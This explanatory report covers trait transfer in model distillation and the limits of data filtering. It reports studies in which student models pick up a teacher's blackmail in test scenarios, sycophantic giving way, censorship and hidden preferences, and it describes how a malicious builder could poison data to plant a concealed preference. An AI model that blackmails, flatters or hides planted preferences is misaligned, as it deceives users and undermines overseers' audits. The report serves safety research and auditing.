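Other traits do pass between unrelated models. In an experiment known as phantom transfer, a prompt makes the teacher favour a target such as the United Kingdom, and the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing number sequences. A judge model that knows the target removes every answer in which it finds even a subtle sign of the preference. Students still acquire the preference, including students with a different base model. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the filtered data, which people and judge models could often identify by reading the answers. For example, an answer about London that mentions rain or fish and chips might pass the filter. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) connects transfer across models with training questions that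 cover a broad range of subjects, as instruction-tuning data does.

#### Refusals and political slant

*R1dacted* (2025) tested the six students that DeepSeek itself trained on R1's outputs, using 10,030 prompts on subjects that R1 tends to censor. A sample refusal from one of them doesn't address the question. It states only that the model is DeepSeek-R1, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and refers the user to the official documentation.

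*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter student DeepSeek built on Llama produced an empty think block before 96% of its refusals. The original Llama had no think block, so this pattern must come from DeepSeek's training. An empty block doesn't reliably indicate a refusal, however, since only 60% of the responses with one were refusals.

These students learned from full traces. The closest test of answer-only data is *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), by Arthur Conmy, who ran the relevant experiments with thinking off. His teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts it was asked about, on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It answered 20,000 prompts drawn from the same distribution as Olmo 3's Think data. A classifier found only four examples on subjects sensitive in China, and Conmy removed them.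 He then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from another company, on the rest. The student denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training.

More filtering could hardly have helped, because almost nothing was left to remove. Adding 660 questions about China did change the result. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen answered those questions, and about 5% when Gemma 3 answered them honestly. Conmy notes that the slant may have come through answers about politics in general, which his filter wouldn't have caught.

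#### Claims to be the teacher

Identity claims seem much easier to remove. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on answers from Gemma 3, Google's open model, which tends to express despair when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. The student expressed more of this negative emotion than a control student trained on Llama's answers, and tended to identify as Gemma. When he deleted every answer containing words such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" from the training data, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but remained just as negative.

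Deleting the negative answers worked poorly. After a judge removed 1,011 of the 20,000 examples, the student's replies averaged 0.68 on a ten-point scale of negative emotion. Removing 1,988 lowered this only to 0.63. A word search finds the few explicit statements that contain a name, but a gloomy tone can be present at a low level in thousands of answers. Ai2's filter for mentions of other developers should therefore have worked well against false claims of identity in Olmo 3, but it wouldn't have stopped a teacher's manner from passing to the student.

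#### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemini. It covers three traits: negative emotion, a refusal to believe that the year is 2026, and a readiness to blackmail someone in an artificial test scenario. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts. The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has different starting weights, but did neither when they were the ones Ai2 had used, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Unlike in Conmy's experiment, negative emotion hardly depended on which teacher had written the answers.

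They then looked for the examples responsible for the date confusion and the blackmail. Answers that mentioned a date made up about 7% of the data and role-playing answers about 5%. Deleting either group had almost no effect on the corresponding trait. Keeping the prompts but substituting the answers that Ai2 had used removed it. Conmy replicated this for blackmail, with Gemma 4 as the teacher and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super as the student. Training raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-playing prompts left it at 26%, and replacing their answers with another model's lowered it to 8.7%. (Thinking was on in this experiment, so it isn't evidence about stripped data.)

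A likely reason is that deleting answers leaves the student with no example of how to behave in such situations, so it acts like the kind of model the remaining answers suggest it is. Replacing the answers gives it a different example to follow.

As Google DeepMind increased the share of Gemini's answers in a mix of data from different teachers, the student's confusion about the date rose smoothly, while blackmail appeared with fairly little Gemini data. A small contribution from one teacher may therefore be enough to pass on some traits.

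#### Flattery

The evidence on flattery comes from tracking models through training rather than from teacher-student experiments. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 series of open models and measured how readily each model abandoned a moral verdict when the user disagreed. In most series, the models already gave way to users before instruction tuning. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B was 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict if the user disagreed. Soon after Ai2 introduced data containing instructions, the increase was 59 points. Later training changed that figure by 15 points or less, lowering it in the Instruct model and raising it in the Think model.

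Fine-tuning had more influence on which questions a model gave way on. Students of the same teacher might therefore give way on similar questions, but the study didn't test this. Flattery in a student doesn't necessarily come from the teacher's answers.

### Filtering Olmo 3's training data

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tried to trace a model's habits to particular training examples. They took Olmo 3 7B before instruction tuning and trained an adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for the Think model. These examples included reasoning traces.

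They picked seven habits that appeared after training:

- using bold type and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning towards liberal political positions;
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

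For each habit, the researchers scored every example by how much it seemed to contribute to the habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. The scoring methods included a judge model, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and gradient-based estimates. For every habit except refusal, removing the top-scoring examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use that combination less often. The researchers also deleted every bold marker from the training text, but the model used bold as often as before.

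The scoring methods did work when the source was narrow. As a check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations and had each method remove half of the mixture.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
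| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based estimate | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation-based estimate | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.00% |

So bad tools don't fully explain the failure on the other habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that most of these habits belong to an assistant role the model had already learned from instructions and reasoning in its pretraining data. Training on almost any set of answers would then move the model into this role and bring out its habits. Two results support this explanation. Training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, and when they started the untrained model's reasoning with "Okay," it behaved more like the trained one.

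Refusal was different. Training on coding problems didn't produce it, and the opening "Okay," had no effect, but restoring the examples that the judge or the probe had linked to refusal brought it back. The model seems to have learned refusal from particular examples, so a builder can remove it by deleting those examples.

Rosser and Lee acknowledge that every example might instead teach the habits slightly. Their experiments with a checkpoint from before training on the instruction data don't rule this out. That model took four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, but it developed most of the same habits, and filtering worked only somewhat better. Rosser and Lee also used a small adapter and a small sample. Feng and colleagues found that adapters strengthen the transfer of hidden preferences, so filtering might affect the habits differently with full fine-tuning.

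The results are also consistent with Conmy's. A model may present both sides after training on code because it learned an assistant role in pretraining, but that role can't explain why Llama began to deny what happened at Tiananmen after training on Qwen's answers. A trait specific to one teacher has to come from that teacher's text, even if no single answer reveals it.

### Whether stripping makes this better or worse

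Stripping the reasoning removes most of the teacher's text, so it should also remove some of the teacher's influence on the student. Cloud and colleagues showed that reasoning traces can carry a trait, and some traits appear mainly in the traces. For example, if a teacher questions a document's date in its reasoning but then summarizes the document normally, the stripped pair doesn't mention the doubt. Nobody has measured how much stripping reduces the transfer of traits.

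Answers can transmit a teacher's traits even without the reasoning. Conmy's Qwen teacher wrote no reasoning traces, yet its slant still passed to Llama. Ten numbers per reply were enough to transmit an animal preference. Shorter answers aren't necessarily safer. When van der Weijden and colleagues restricted the teacher to single digits, which leave less room for a hidden signal than three-digit numbers, the effect became stronger.

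The choice of which text to train on can give a model a trait, even without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, took lists of truly random numbers, calculated which ones would push a model away from naming a certain animal, and left those out of the loss. This changed the trained model's favourite animal. An ordinary correctness filter is unlikely to do the same by accident, but a malicious builder could deliberately select data to hide a preference in a dataset in which every answer is correct.

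Removing the reasoning also removes evidence of censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with its answers on the 99 subjects it censored most. In nearly all cases, the trace contained more of the prompt's sensitive terms than the answer did. Some of this difference is expected because traces are usually longer. Still, a checker who can read both may notice that R1 recalled an event and then left it out of the answer, which on its own may look like a bland but complete summary. Losing the empty think block before a refusal matters less, since a refusal is usually easy to recognize from its wording.

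Rosser and Lee's judge read the traces with instructions to look for uncritical reasoning, but its selections did no better than random ones on most habits. Traces are therefore likely to help with specific omissions and refusals, but much less with a general manner or slant.

Removing the reasoning traces probably lowers the risk of the student picking up the teacher's traits a little and makes the data harder to audit, unless the builder keeps the traces in a separate file. This is an inference, because the experiments that measured transfer didn't compare the same teacher's answers with and without their traces.

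Reading the data misses a lot, so it makes sense to test the student as well. Using Google DeepMind's method, a builder can train two small students on the same prompts, with answers from different teachers, and compare their behaviour on sensitive questions. If only one student denies well-known facts, the cause is in its teacher's answers, even if nobody can find it by reading them. In Conmy's experiment with Gemma, generating the answers cost about $3 and training the student cost $30.
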